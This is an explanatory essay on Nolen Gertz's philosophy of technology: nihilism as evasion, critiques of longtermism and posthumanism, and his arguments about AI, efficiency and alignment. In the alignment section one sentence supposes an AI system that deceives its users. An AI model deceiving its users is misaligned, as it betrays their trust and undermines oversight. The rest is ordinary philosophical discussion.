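# Nolen Gertz on nihilism, longtermism and effective altruism

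## Who is Nolen Gertz, and what do nihilism and longtermism mean here?

Nolen Gertz is a philosopher of technology who argues that people use their devices, and their hopes for future devices, to avoid living the lives they have. He calls this avoidance nihilism, a word he takes from the nineteenth-century German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It developed largely within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Many longtermists worry most about human extinction, including extinction caused by artificial intelligence. Gertz has written no book about longtermism or effective altruism, but his account of nihilism is relevant to any outlook that weighs the present against a future that does not yet exist. Whether it counts against longtermism depends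 a good deal on what he means by nihilism.

Gertz is Associate Professor of Applied Philosophy at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, which describes his field as the intersection of political philosophy, existential phenomenology (roughly, the study of human existence as people live it) and philosophy of technology. His first book, *The Philosophy of War and Exile* (2014), is about why so many soldiers kill themselves. In *'Another word for nihilism could be suicide'*, a 2019 interview with Michaela Nesvarova for the university's magazine, he said it was already a book about nihilism "in a way". *Nihilism and Technology* followed in 2018. MIT Press liked that manuscript but wanted something shorter for general bookshops, so Gertz put his unused ideas into *Nihilism* (2019), which is half the length, and wrote the two books side by side. He has since developed the argument in a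 2023 essay on posthumanism and an updated 2024 edition of the technology book. Perlego's *Nihilism and Technology* (2024) lists a new chapter in that edition called "The AI Christ".

### Nihilism as evasion

In ordinary speech, a nihilist is someone who doesn't care. Gertz starts from that usage in his 2018 book, where he glosses nihilism as "who cares?". The philosopher John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Does Technology Induce Nihilism?* (2019), thinks Gertz never moves very far from it. That reading is hard to reconcile with the book Gertz published a week after Danaher's post. *What Nihilism Is Not*, an excerpt from that book, distinguishes nihilism from three attitudes that people commonly confuse with it, including apathy. Unlike an apathetic person, who feels nothing, a nihilist may feel a great deal, but about something that is itself nothing.

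The contrast with pessimism better explains what Gertz means by nihilism. Both can begin in despair at death, unfulfilled desires and failed actions. A pessimist dwells on this despair. Gertz imagines one at the bottom of a well who refuses to be rescued because everyone is going to die anyway. A nihilist hides from the despair, often without noticing, which is why Gertz thinks people can be nihilists without knowing it. He illustrates this with a scene from the film *Annie Hall* in which Woody Allen's character stops a happy-looking couple in the street and asks how they account for their happiness. They reply that they are shallow and have no ideas. Gertz sees nihilism in the lack of anything behind their happiness when they are asked to explain it, rather than in the happiness itself.

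It follows that nihilism is closer to optimism than to gloom. People who trust that things will work out can wait for that to happen, or for someone else to make it happen. Gertz distrusts idealism for a related reason, and his example is Plato's *Republic*. In the dialogue, Thrasymachus cynically defines justice as a trick the strong play on the weak. Socrates cannot beat him by pointing at the visible world, so he appeals to an invisible one that he considers more real. Gertz considers this appeal nihilistic. A utopia is by definition a world that does not exist, and he argues that the more attention people give to how things ought to be, the less they have left for how things are.

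The 2018 book puts the same thought in terms of meaning. In a passage that James Poulos quotes at length in *Netflix and Nil* (2019), Gertz describes nihilism as the search for a source of meaning outside our lives, which results in our not living them. He denies that nihilism means life is meaningless. Carissa Ma's review, *Nihilism and Technology* (2018), quotes a related description of nihilism as "positing the existence of a world beyond ours, a better world". By this standard, a busy, cheerful and generous person can be a nihilist, and so can a devout one.

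Danaher distinguishes metaphysical nihilism, the claim that there are no facts about what is good or obligatory, from practical nihilism, which is living as though there were none. He says Gertz is concerned with the practical kind but seems to take the metaphysical kind for granted, which leaves him no ground for urging anyone to live differently. This contradiction arises only if Gertz does assume metaphysical nihilism, which looks doubtful. When The Irish Times asked him for a definition, in *Why Nietzsche wouldn't go near social media*, Gertz went through the ethical, epistemological and cosmological senses of the word and said that the one he takes from Nietzsche is "a sort of evasiveness", an attempt to avoid certain aspects of reality. A person can object to evasion without denying that values exist. Part of Danaher's objection still holds, because Gertz needs to explain why facing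 reality is better than comfortably avoiding it, and calling the avoidance "nihilism" doesn't explain that.

### The ascetic priest and the streaming service

Nietzsche's own treatment of evasion centres on the ascetic priest, the subject of much of the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). The priest ministers to people who suffer and do not know why. He teaches them to see this life as a bridge to another kind of existence, or as a wrong road. Sufferers look for someone to blame, and the priest tells them to blame themselves and to see their pain as punishment for sin. This gives their suffering a meaning and stops resentment from tearing the community apart. Nietzsche grants that the ascetic ideal, though hostile to life, helps a weakened form of life preserve itself. But the priest treats only the patient's misery, not the sickness behind it, and his strongest remedies make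 the patient sicker. Gertz summarises this by saying that Nietzsche thought of priests as "bad doctors".

Nietzsche lists five remedies. One is to dull all feeling and desire until the sufferer is almost hibernating. Another is mechanical work, which takes up so much of the sufferer's limited attention that little is left for pain. The priest also prescribes small pleasures, chiefly that of doing good to others, which makes the sufferer feel slightly superior. He gathers the weak into a herd, where each can forget himself in the group. Finally, he provokes violent emotions, above all guilt, which drive out dull misery for a while but leave the sufferer worse off afterwards.

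In *What Nihilism Is Not*, Gertz follows Nietzsche's attack on the "morality of pity", which holds that helpers raise themselves by reducing other people to their neediness. Gertz argues that someone who enjoys feeling pity has a motive to help the individuals who arouse it, but much less motive to end the injustice that made them pitiable. Such a person also avoids noticing that the difference between helper and helped may be luck.

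In *Nihilism and Technology*, Gertz gives each of the five remedies a present-day form and its own chapter. Ma's review and John Sullins's, also titled *Nihilism and Technology*, agree on the names of these forms.

| Nietzsche's remedy | Gertz's name for the modern form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hypnosis | Techno-hypnosis | Netflix, YouTube, Pokémon Go |
| Mechanical activity | Data-driven activity | Fitbit targets, Amazon warehouse work |
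| Petty pleasures | Pleasure economics | Kickstarter, GoFundMe, Tinder |
| Herd instinct | Herd networking | Facebook, emojis |
| Orgies of feeling | Orgies of clicking | Trolling and shaming on social media |

Streaming television illustrates Gertz's analysis, which starts with people's avoidance of silence and their own thoughts. A television fills the silence at home, and screens on phones, trains and aeroplanes fill the gaps between viewing sessions. This relieves the discomfort for a while but does not remove its cause. In Mare's *Why we don't want freedom of choice*, Gertz says that Netflix first presented itself as an enormous library from which viewers could pick what they liked, then found that they preferred recommendations and an autoplay feature that starts the next programme for them. He thinks this is because choosing is hard and people want to escape it. If being human consists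 partly in the struggle to choose, as he suggested to Nesvarova, then a viewer who hands the choice to an algorithm gives up part of being human. Afterwards, people say that they cannot believe they spent all day on the computer. They do not say, in the words LSE Blogs quotes from the book, that they cannot believe they are "not taking responsibility" for having done so.

Gertz holds viewers responsible rather than treating them as victims. He told The Irish Times that one can think of technology companies as modern-day priests, but he told Mare that the problem is "us, the users", and that people who are angry at Mark Zuckerberg mistake a symbol for the cause. He also declines to call technology bad in itself. He takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde the idea that a device amplifies some human ability while making us less aware that it is shaping what we do.

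Danaher reports that Gertz supplies statistics on the hours people spend watching video, but those hours do not show that viewers are running away from anything. People may prefer autoplay because they are tired or because they trust the recommendation. Danaher doubts that anyone can wholly leave "reality", since real things happen to people in virtual places too. He also points out that some games and simulations train skill and moral agency, while television viewers only watch. Gertz has therefore described a pattern that a technology can serve, and whether it does has to be judged for each technology, and perhaps for each user.

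Gertz's remedy is what Nietzsche called active nihilism. A passive nihilist surrenders to whatever values are available, Christian or consumerist, while an active nihilist keeps questioning those values and destroys the ones that fail, to make room for others that he or she can believe in. Gertz ends the 2018 book hoping that technology will turn passive nihilists into active ones by making people who try to become better humans ask what "better" means. There he criticizes transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits, and discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. Sullins finds this part of the book too quick and close to a straw man, because Gertz treats careful philosophers of technology such as Shannon Vallor as if they belonged with Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

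### Existential risk and the longtermist sum

Much of longtermism also begins with Bostrom. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, he introduced that term in 2002 for an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and in 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in part to study such risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. (Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.) Toby Ord estimated the dangers one by one in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of a collision with an asteroid at least ten kilometres across in the next hundred years at 1 in 150 million. William MacAskill helped to found effective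 altruism and later introduced longtermism to general readers with *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hilary Greaves has done much to make the ideas precise. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, she pointed out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe must lie in its dying out early.

The publisher's description of Oxford University Press' *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) defines longtermism as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the chief moral priorities of the present. Strong longtermism goes further. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) hold that impact on the far future, which they take to start about a century from now, is the most important feature of our actions today. They claim that in the most important decisions people face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close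 to the best for the far future and does most of its good there. They do not say that present-day benefits are small, only that the benefits available in the far future are many times larger.

Their case is at bottom a comparison of two numbers. For the present they take insecticide-treated bednets, which according to the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $4,000, so that $100 saves 0.025 lives. For the future they take the expected number of people still to come, and their main estimate is 10²⁴. Such a figure can survive a lot of scepticism, because the largest scenarios dominate any average: a credence of one in ten thousand that humanity fills the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² expected lives. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, performs the division that puts the two numbers on one scale:

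0.025 lives ÷ 10²⁴ lives = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶

If $100 lowers the probability of extinction by that amount, it does as much good as $100 spent on bednets. According to the post, the same reasoning makes it worth spending the entire gross domestic product of the United States to reduce existential risk by half a trillionth of one per cent. The critic means this as a warning, since almost any speculative project would meet such a low threshold.

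Greaves and MacAskill recognise the danger of resting their whole case on tiny credences in vast futures, so they rerun their examples with far smaller populations. In the most cautious case, with 10¹⁴ lives, humanity never leaves the Earth and no digital minds exist. Spending on the search for the remaining large asteroids then does much less good than spending on bednets, and spending on pandemic preparedness does slightly less. Only work on the safety of artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every domain) still does far more good than bednets, saving the equivalent of 100 lives per $100. That result assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would prevent one in a hundred of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. They concede that no hard quantitative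 evidence supports cost-effectiveness estimates of this kind, so their argument depends most on expert judgement about AI when they use their most cautious population figures.

It also depends on moral premises. The central one, which Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The 2021 calculation also equates value with total welfare, though Greaves and MacAskill argue that their conclusion holds under several other ways of counting value. They use "human" unusually broadly, to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even those that belong to another species or are not biological.

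## Why does Gertz call hopes for a posthuman future a revolt against responsibility?

Gertz argues that hopes for a world without humans help the people damaging the present world escape blame. He makes this argument in *Posthumanism's Revolt Against Responsibility*, an essay that Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, published in November 2023. The essay discusses *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), a short book by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch about thinkers who would be content to see humans replaced by another kind of being or die out without successors.

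### What Kirsch claims

Kirsch describes two groups that disagree about almost everything, except that humanity's reign on Earth will soon end and that we should welcome this. He calls one group Anthropocene antihumanists, after the proposed name for a period in which human activity shapes the whole planet. In *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, adapted from the book for The Atlantic, he distinguishes them from ordinary environmentalists, who want to protect nature from people but also for people's benefit. Rachel Carson, for example, attacked the careless use of pesticides in *Silent Spring*, but she never denied that people had a right to use them. Antihumanists think humanity has already condemned itself and deserves it. Some look forward to extinction, while others expect only civilization to collapse. Kirsch's examples include the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the universe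 would lose nothing of unique value if there were no people.

Transhumanists admire the science and technology that antihumanists blame. They hope that genetic engineering, nanotechnology or artificial intelligence will produce posthumans, beings with abilities so far beyond ours that we could no longer clearly call them human. In The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, another adaptation from the book, Kirsch pictures humanity on a crumbling ledge, with antihumanists expecting us to fall and transhumanists expecting us to climb. He counts Toby Ord among the transhumanists because Ord thinks that reaching our full potential would probably turn us into something beyond present humanity. Ord's main concern in *The Precipice*, however, is to prevent extinction.

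Kirsch does not try to settle whether either group is right about the future. Jesus told his followers that some of them would live to see the world end, and Kirsch observes that this promise changed the world even though the end did not come. He thinks the revolt against humanity could also have large effects, even if its predictions don't come true. In his view, it appeals to people committed to science because it offers them an absolute moral purpose, though one that requires sacrificing their own species.

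### From guilty humanity to the saviour company

Gertz starts with the antihumanists. He accepts that human action is changing the climate and that governments are doing far too little about it. But he thinks antihumanists confuse the destructiveness of particular humans with that of humanity. Many people take public transport, recycle and think about what they buy, but this isn't enough because corporations and governments cause most of the damage. Gertz therefore prefers the word "Capitalocene", which he takes from Jason W. Moore, Donna Haraway and others. He writes that "to see everyone as responsible is to see no one as responsible". A company that can blame human nature for climate change has no reason to change its business.

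That slogan is false as a general rule, because ten people can share responsibility for a restaurant bill even if one of them drank most of the wine. But it works better as a point about excuses. We normally blame people for what they could have done differently. If humans are destructive by nature, then no board or ministry could have acted differently, and none has a decision to reverse.

An antihumanist could answer that the destruction began long before capitalism. Some of the evidence appears in *What is Transhumanism?*, a long FAQ from Humanity+, the transhumanist movement's main membership organization. It lists the deforestation of England and the Mediterranean, the ancient Mesopotamian farmland ruined by salt from irrigation, and the overhunting of big game almost everywhere. These cases make "Capitalocene" a poor name for the whole history of environmental harm, but they do not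 weaken Gertz's argument about the present climate, because he is asking who can stop the damage now.

This position is in some tension with his earlier interviews, in which he blamed users of technology and not Mark Zuckerberg. The two positions are compatible if they concern different harms. A viewer who lets an algorithm choose every programme gives up their own freedom and can take it back, whereas a commuter who gives up driving has almost no effect on the climate. Gertz objects to excuses in both cases, but he has moved from the excuses people make for themselves to those they unintentionally make for the powerful.

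He then argues that antihumanism leads to transhumanism. Someone who believes that the species is corrupt, but recoils from extinction, may welcome the idea of a better replacement for humanity. Gertz finds two large assumptions in this idea. One is that technology will keep advancing as it has so far, which makes predictions about posthumans look like logic when they are ideology. The other is that our replacement would be our salvation, which can be true only if the posthuman is in some sense still us. Gertz concludes that transhumanists must think of a person's identity as software that can be moved from the body to new hardware.

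Gertz doubts that this is possible, but he thinks it matters more whether investors find it plausible. Immortality tempts everyone, perhaps ageing billionaires most of all. They could spend their money on the climate instead, but antihumanists have made that look futile. Executives whose industry helped to cause the crisis can then present more technology as the only way out. Virtual beings would also need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, so the supposed solution would add to the damage that made people despair.

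### The ascetic priest divides his work

Gertz mentions Nietzsche only in the last paragraph of the essay, where he compares antihumanists and transhumanists to the ascetic priest, who offers sufferers a cure that makes them sicker. Both groups regard humanity as fundamentally sick, and they prescribe extinction or replacement.

Each group resembles the priest only in part. Antihumanists take over his message of guilt. Transhumanists, as Gertz describes them, blame nature for our limits, so they don't need guilt, but they share the priest's promise of another kind of existence. The resemblance is therefore complete only when the two views are combined, which is how Gertz thinks they do their harm.

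Gertz is confident that Nietzsche would have rejected transhumanism. But transhumanists can also appeal to Nietzsche, who wrote that the human being is something to be overcome. The philosopher Max More says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that this language inspired some modern transhumanists, though he admits that Nietzsche seems to have seen no role for technology in the change. Rodríguez González discusses Stefan Sorgner, a Nietzschean transhumanist who has to be sceptical of mind uploading because Nietzsche's "overhuman" is not compatible with every idea of the posthuman. Gertz's appeal to Nietzsche is therefore strongest against people who want to leave the body behind.

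The other three contributors to the Commonweal symposium answer Kirsch on different grounds. Gilbert Meilaender, in *Preserving Hope for Humanity*, defends birth and bodily life as goods that Christians honour because God took a human body. John F. Haught, in *An Awakening Universe*, treats human thought as part of the unfinished story of the cosmos and leaves room for a morally restrained transhumanism. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, comes closest to Gertz when he argues in *Is AI Poised to Replace Humanity?* that critics should deflate the promises of AI companies, which benefit commercially from talk of an inevitable merger between humans and machines.

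### How much depends on uploading minds?

Gertz writes that transhumanism requires us to be able to move our identities out of our bodies. Many transhumanists would deny this. Stolyarov (2013), in *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same*, says that a favourable view of uploading is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a transhumanist. He would rather keep repairing the biological body and add artificial parts as needed. He also shares the common worry that a copy of a mind would not carry over the original person's own point of view. He thinks uploading could preserve that point of view, if at all, only by replacing neurons gradually, without interrupting the person's experience.

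Humanity+ also rejects the word "replacement". Its stated goal is to give people alive today, and those born later, the option of becoming posthuman, and it holds that letting existing people die to make room for better ones would be wrong. Gertz anticipates part of this reply. He acknowledges that transhumanists see the posthuman as an improved version of us, but argues that they have to show we would survive the improvement. A woman who reaches 170 with repaired arteries is plainly the same woman. Survival is less clear for the posthumans described in the same document who might discard their bodies and live as information patterns on computer networks. Gertz's objection gets stronger as the proposed changes get more radical, but he states it as if it applied equally to all of them.

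Gertz's argument about responsibility depends on uploading. People with repaired bodies would still have to breathe and eat, so they would have good reason to keep the Earth habitable. García-Barranquero (2021) notes that we could survive the destruction of the biosphere if our immortality were not biological. Only this kind of transhumanism lets an investor give up on the planet, and even then, as Gertz's remark about data centres implies, someone would have to supply the electricity.

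Gertz argues only briefly that uploading cannot work. He calls the idea a simplistic form of mind-body dualism and says that even Descartes did not believe the mind could be separated from the body, since he denied that a mind is in its body as a sailor is in a ship. Gertz leaves out that Descartes argues in the same *Meditation* that the mind is really distinct from the body and could exist without it.

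A better reply from More is that critics confuse dualism with functionalism. Dualists think that mind and body are different kinds of thing, whereas functionalists define a mental state by how it responds to the senses, interacts with other mental states and produces behaviour. For functionalists, a mental state must exist in some physical system, but that system need not be made of neurons. If More is right, believers in uploading are physicalists, and Gertz mislabels their view as dualism.

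That doesn't settle whether uploading would work. Gertz also appeals to the "hard problem of consciousness", the problem of explaining how something entirely physical can have experiences. Since nobody has solved it, nobody can promise that a computer with the right functions would have experiences. But for the same reason, Gertz isn't justified in saying flatly that minds cannot be reduced to brains, or brains to computers. In *A World Beyond Us*, a review of Kirsch's book, David E. Cooper (2023) argues that our thoughts and moods are unimaginable apart from our practical, bodily dealings with the world, so treating a mind as an information-processing system leaves out something essential. Gertz could have used this argument. A functionalist might reply by giving the uploaded mind a real or simulated body, but then the mind would no longer be software that can do without one.

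Current technology is also far from what uploading would need. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method had yet recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any organism's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells and electrical spikes. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours. Simulations on large computer clusters have approached the scale of a human brain, but only by simplifying its biology.

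Gertz is less fair to Kirsch on this point. Kirsch says that transhumanists overpromise but are extrapolating from "developments that are undeniably real", and Gertz replies that many of these developments, such as uploaded minds, are not real. But in the version that The American Scholar printed, Kirsch goes on to give two real examples. The next sentence is about CRISPR, the gene-editing tool whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2020, and Kirsch then mentions the first gene-edited babies, whose birth a Chinese scientist announced in 2018.

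Gertz's complaint about projecting past progress into the future has more support. Humanity+ argues from trends, such as science and technology doubling roughly every 15 years since the late nineteenth century, and says that only an abrupt reversal would prevent the changes many transhumanists expect this century. But it also concedes that one could list as many failed predictions of breakthroughs as failed predictions that something was impossible. More goes further, saying that transhumanism depends on no specific forecast and that progress is possible but not inevitable. Gertz's criticism therefore applies much less to More than to Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 expected technologies to reverse ageing by the 2010s.

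### Interests and truth

A belief may be true even if wealthy investors benefit from it. A drug company profits when people think its vaccine works, and the vaccine may still work. Gertz therefore could not refute transhumanism just by pointing to billionaires. He can answer that he gives separate reasons for doubting uploading, and that he mentions investors' interests to explain why a doubtful idea attracts so much money and attention. Kirsch had made influence the main question, so it is reasonable to ask who gains from it.

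Gertz offers little evidence for this explanation. He names no investor who gave up on the climate and funded digital immortality instead. Kirsch mentions Calico, the anti-ageing company that Google's founders set up, and Peter Thiel's investments in life-extension research, but neither involves uploading, and Kirsch does not suggest that despair about the climate motivated them. Cooper also doubts that transhumanism and antihumanism are as close as Kirsch claims. Transhumanists tend to see humanity as immature, not wicked, and a species as greedy and short-sighted as antihumanists describe could hardly design a future worth wanting. Few people are therefore likely to hold both views. But Gertz needs only the weaker claim that both can influence the same public, antihumanism by discouraging action on the climate and transhumanism by offering something else to fund.

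Humanity+'s answers to questions about the environment and present-day poverty partly support Gertz's view. Asked whether people should concentrate on current problems, it replies, "We should do both." It also expects molecular nanotechnology to clean up much of the mess that present manufacturing makes. Gertz worries about just this kind of promise, that a technology that does not yet exist will repair the damage done by existing ones. But in the same passage Humanity+ blames pollution partly on governments that give environmental protection too little priority, so it has not given up on politics.

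Kirsch's defenders could object that he set out to introduce these ideas, not refute them. Gertz grants this but replies that a full introduction would include the basic objections, and that leaving them out makes the ideas look more convincing than they are. Kirsch also can't fully claim neutrality about transhumanism, because he assesses one of its opponents, the bioethicist Leon Kass, and finds Kass's appeal to the "wisdom of repugnance" incoherent. A review in The New York Review of Books makes a complaint close to Gertz's, that Kirsch pays little or no attention to transhumanism's roots in capitalist individualism.

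Charles T. Rubin, in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, his review of the book for The New Atlantis, also accuses those who welcome extinction of irresponsibility. He adopts the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that we have a duty to work for humanity's continued existence, and he argues that people who expect no descendants will lose their reasons to maintain institutions, build for the long term or have children. Rubin thinks the revolt against humanity betrays the people who would come after us, while Gertz is mainly concerned with people alive now, and with the companies and governments that the revolt allows to carry on as before.

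## What does Gertz think is the real danger of AI?

Gertz thinks people should worry less about AI than about the way of thinking that makes them want it. He explains why in *More than Machines?* (2023), an essay Commonweal published four months before the one on posthumanism. Hollywood's screenwriters had recently voted to strike, partly because studios refused to negotiate limits on using AI to write scripts. Teachers, meanwhile, could no longer be sure who had written their students' homework. Both groups seemed forced to either fight AI or embrace it. Gertz asks whether those are the only options, and why companies keep developing AI when even their chief executives worry that it threatens humanity. He finds an answer in the work of Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a French philosopher, sociologist and theologian.

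### Efficiency as the measure of everything

Ellul's central concept is technique. Ordinarily a technique is a way of doing something that suits a particular purpose, such as a painter's or a chef's. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul gives the word a wider sense, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. Translators sometimes render it as "technology", which can mislead English readers, because an office that runs on forms and targets is full of technique even if it has no computers.

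Gertz follows Ellul's account of how technique takes over. People start to pay more attention to how they do things than to why, and they look for the most efficient way to do each task. Eventually "good" comes to mean "efficient". A good screenwriter is then someone who turns out profitable scripts quickly, whether or not the scripts have merit.

Machines suit such a society because they do one thing in the shortest time with the least effort. Ellul did not expect them to free people from work, since machines break down and people have to learn to build, maintain and repair them. Gertz thinks this helps explain why science and engineering have displaced the humanities in education. He argues that people with only a technical education can judge a machine only by its efficiency, and see no need to judge it in any other way because they think of machines as neutral means to human ends. Gertz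 replies that using a tool can change what its user wants. Operating a drone, like holding a gun, is likely to alter how someone sees the world, so he objects to the assumption behind the slogan "Drones for Good" that only the operator's intentions matter.

But efficiency can't be the only value, because it measures how much of something we get from a given amount of money or effort, and somebody has to decide what that something is. A hospital can only be efficient at something specific, such as curing patients or discharging them. Gertz's argument needs a weaker claim, that people who prize efficiency tend to choose results they can count. A film studio can count scripts and ticket sales much more easily than it can measure whether a film was worth making.

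### The student's essay

Gertz applies this to a student who has ChatGPT write an essay. The student writes papers to get a degree, wants the degree to get a job, and wants the job to make money. Each step is only a means to the next, so the quickest way to produce the paper is also the best. Gertz says ChatGPT's papers may be "merely words and sentences strung together based on statistical probabilities", but this doesn't trouble a student who never thought the paper important in itself. The future employer, who also wants to make money efficiently, won't mind either.

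A teacher could argue that the student has misjudged what is efficient. If the point of writing essays is to learn to think, using ChatGPT is like driving round a running track to get fit. This argument doesn't assume that writing has any value in itself, but it depends on employers continuing to want graduates who can think for themselves. Once a machine can do the thinking more cheaply, the teacher needs a different reason for students to write their own essays, and Gertz would say that people should have had one all along.

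The philosophy department at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, has offered such a reason. Weinberg (2026), in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use*, reports that its faculty voted unanimously to forbid AI in its courses, including for summarizing the reading and coming up with ideas. In the policy, the department describes philosophy as cultivating our abilities to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and says that AI undermines all of these goals. Gertz makes the same diagnosis, but in 2023 he doubted that fighting AI would be enough. A ban doesn't change students' reasons for wanting the degree.

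### Humans who act like machines

Gertz worries that even if machines are not becoming more like us, "humans are becoming more like machines", as he writes in the Commonweal essay. Much debate about AI concerns whether programs really think, feel or create, which he considers the wrong worry. Calling thinking a task treats it as a means to some result. Anything that delivers the result has then done the thinking, so a computer that executes commands counts as our equal by definition. People who want to defend human uniqueness list what only humans can do, but because they already regard these activities as tasks, they list only what is unique to humans for now.

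In *AI and the machinization of humans* (2026), a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Gertz, Beerends and Aydin develop this claim. They argue that the field of AI is not creating human-like intelligence but redefining the human in mechanical terms. They discuss three ways in which people are becoming more machine-like:

- Computation replaces human thought.
- Art and culture become subordinate to computation.
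- People stop making decisions actively and passively accept what the statistics recommend.

The paper also explains why people might welcome this. It draws on Nietzsche, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people have no fixed nature and so must decide for themselves who to be, which is a heavy burden. Religion traditionally lightened it by telling people what human nature was and by making a higher power responsible for who they were. The paper argues that AI now seems to play a similar role by relieving people of having to decide who they are and of not knowing what it means to be human.

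This adds a motive missing from the argument about Ellul. A society that prizes efficiency puts pressure on the student, but the student may also be glad to escape the struggle of working out what to say. The explanation also connects Gertz's writing on AI with his idea of nihilism as evasion. He planned to present this explanation to a general audience in an October 2026 lecture, "Irresistible Artificial Intelligence". According to the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give Studium Generale lecture on AI* (2026), he would ask listeners whether AI attracts them because it lets them avoid deep existential questions, while making their lives less meaningful.

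Nietzsche's ascetic priest complicates the comparison with religion, because he tells sufferers to blame themselves, which hardly relieves them of responsibility. Religion could still relieve believers of deciding what a human being is, while leaving them to answer for their sins. A chatbot does not usually demand repentance. Someone who asks it whether to leave a job can have the comfort of being told what to do without the guilt, which might make AI more tempting than religion.

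The paper draws its history of machine-like humans from the writer Lewis Mumford and from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA. Weizenbaum was appalled that his colleagues enjoyed intimate conversations with it, and later wrote a book warning that people had become too much like machines. *Beyond humanism*, an article on relations between humans and chatbots, calls his outlook "reactionary humanism". It criticizes him for treating ELIZA's users as deluded and for telling a moralistic, not entirely coherent fable in which tools first make humans the masters of nature and then alienate them from it. The criticism is also a fair warning for Gertz. If tools have shaped people since the Stone Age, a critic has to specify which human ability a new tool damages, and how. The three examples in the 2026 paper at least suggest which abilities those might be.

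Gertz has been more generous than Weizenbaum to people who talk to chatbots. In *ChatGPT: the route to loneliness?*, published the same year as his essay on Ellul, he compares talking to a chatbot to playing catch with a brick wall, which returns the ball but never throws it. But he also understands why someone might confess to a chatbot, as they might to a cat or a baby, what they would be ashamed to tell another person.

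### Alignment and the ethics of AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. Gertz objects that this effort ignores AI's origin in human values "as they are constituted today." He thinks we should ask whether we can make "human values" align with our humanity.

If engineers build a system that does exactly what its users want, and users mostly want to finish tasks quickly, the system will write the student's essay. Perfect alignment would then speed up the change that Gertz fears. This is a good reason not to treat people's present wishes as the final standard. An alignment researcher could agree and reply that deciding which values a system should follow is part of the alignment problem. Alignment also concerns behaviour that hardly anyone would want. Ellul's readers and impatient managers have equal reason to object to a system that deceives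 its users. Gertz also needs to say more about what "our humanity" is. He suggests that thinking, feeling and creating are ends in themselves, but people who agree on that may still disagree about which values are human ones.

In March 2025 Gertz extended this criticism to AI ethics in general, in a keynote to a Maastricht institute for mental health and neuroscience. In his abstract, given in the University of Twente's *UT philosophy professor Nolen Gertz to give keynote on AI ethics*, he says that AI ethicists assume AI is here to stay and mainly ask how to make it as ethical as possible, and so give up the chance to be genuinely critical. He calls this work "unethical", meaning that it is no longer ethics, not that it is bad. He argues that ethicists should first ask whether AI is a benefit or a risk, for whom, and who gets to decide.

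His slides, *Why AI Ethics is Unethical* (2025), show that he would begin by applying three traditional ethical theories to ChatGPT. He considers who it helps us become (virtue ethics), whether using it is right in principle (Kant's ethics), and whether using it produces the best outcome (consequentialism). He concludes that ChatGPT fails all three tests, but the slides give little supporting argument. The consequentialist verdict is the easiest to challenge, because whether the harms outweigh the benefits depends on facts that change as the systems improve.

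Gertz's slides make a more original argument about bioethics, from which AI ethicists have borrowed many of their principles. He says that people developed bioethics because medical practices could be dangerous but were still necessary. He thinks AI is dangerous but unnecessary, so borrowing from bioethics makes it look as indispensable as medicine. He also argues that although we believe we choose AI as a means to health, the availability of AI changes what we count as "health".

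But bioethicists don't assume that every medical practice is necessary. They discuss cosmetic surgery, and many have concluded that doctors should not clone people at all. Borrowing their principles therefore doesn't commit anyone to accepting AI. Some people in AI ethics also ask whether a technology should be built at all, including those who want to ban autonomous weapons. Gertz allows for such exceptions in his abstract, where he describes the field as focused "primarily, if not solely" on how to improve AI. His complaint is strongest against an ethics committee that can recommend safeguards for a product but has no power to reject it.

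### If AI works

Gertz also denies that AI exists. Perlego's description of the 2024 edition of *Nihilism and Technology* lists "why AI doesn't exist" and "why ChatGPT shouldn't exist" among its new topics, and connects them with the hope that superhuman beings will save us from climate change. In the slides, Gertz attributes a similar view to Weizenbaum, saying he called AI a sham because it did not exist and a scam because it raised money from people who believed it did. Gertz contrasts him with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who inferred that some programs were AI because we could not understand them, whereas Weizenbaum thought people merely claimed they were.

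"AI doesn't exist" could mean that no program understands anything, or that the programs cannot do what companies say they can. The second claim is now very hard to defend. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof combines a language model with a program that learns by trial and error, and it wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

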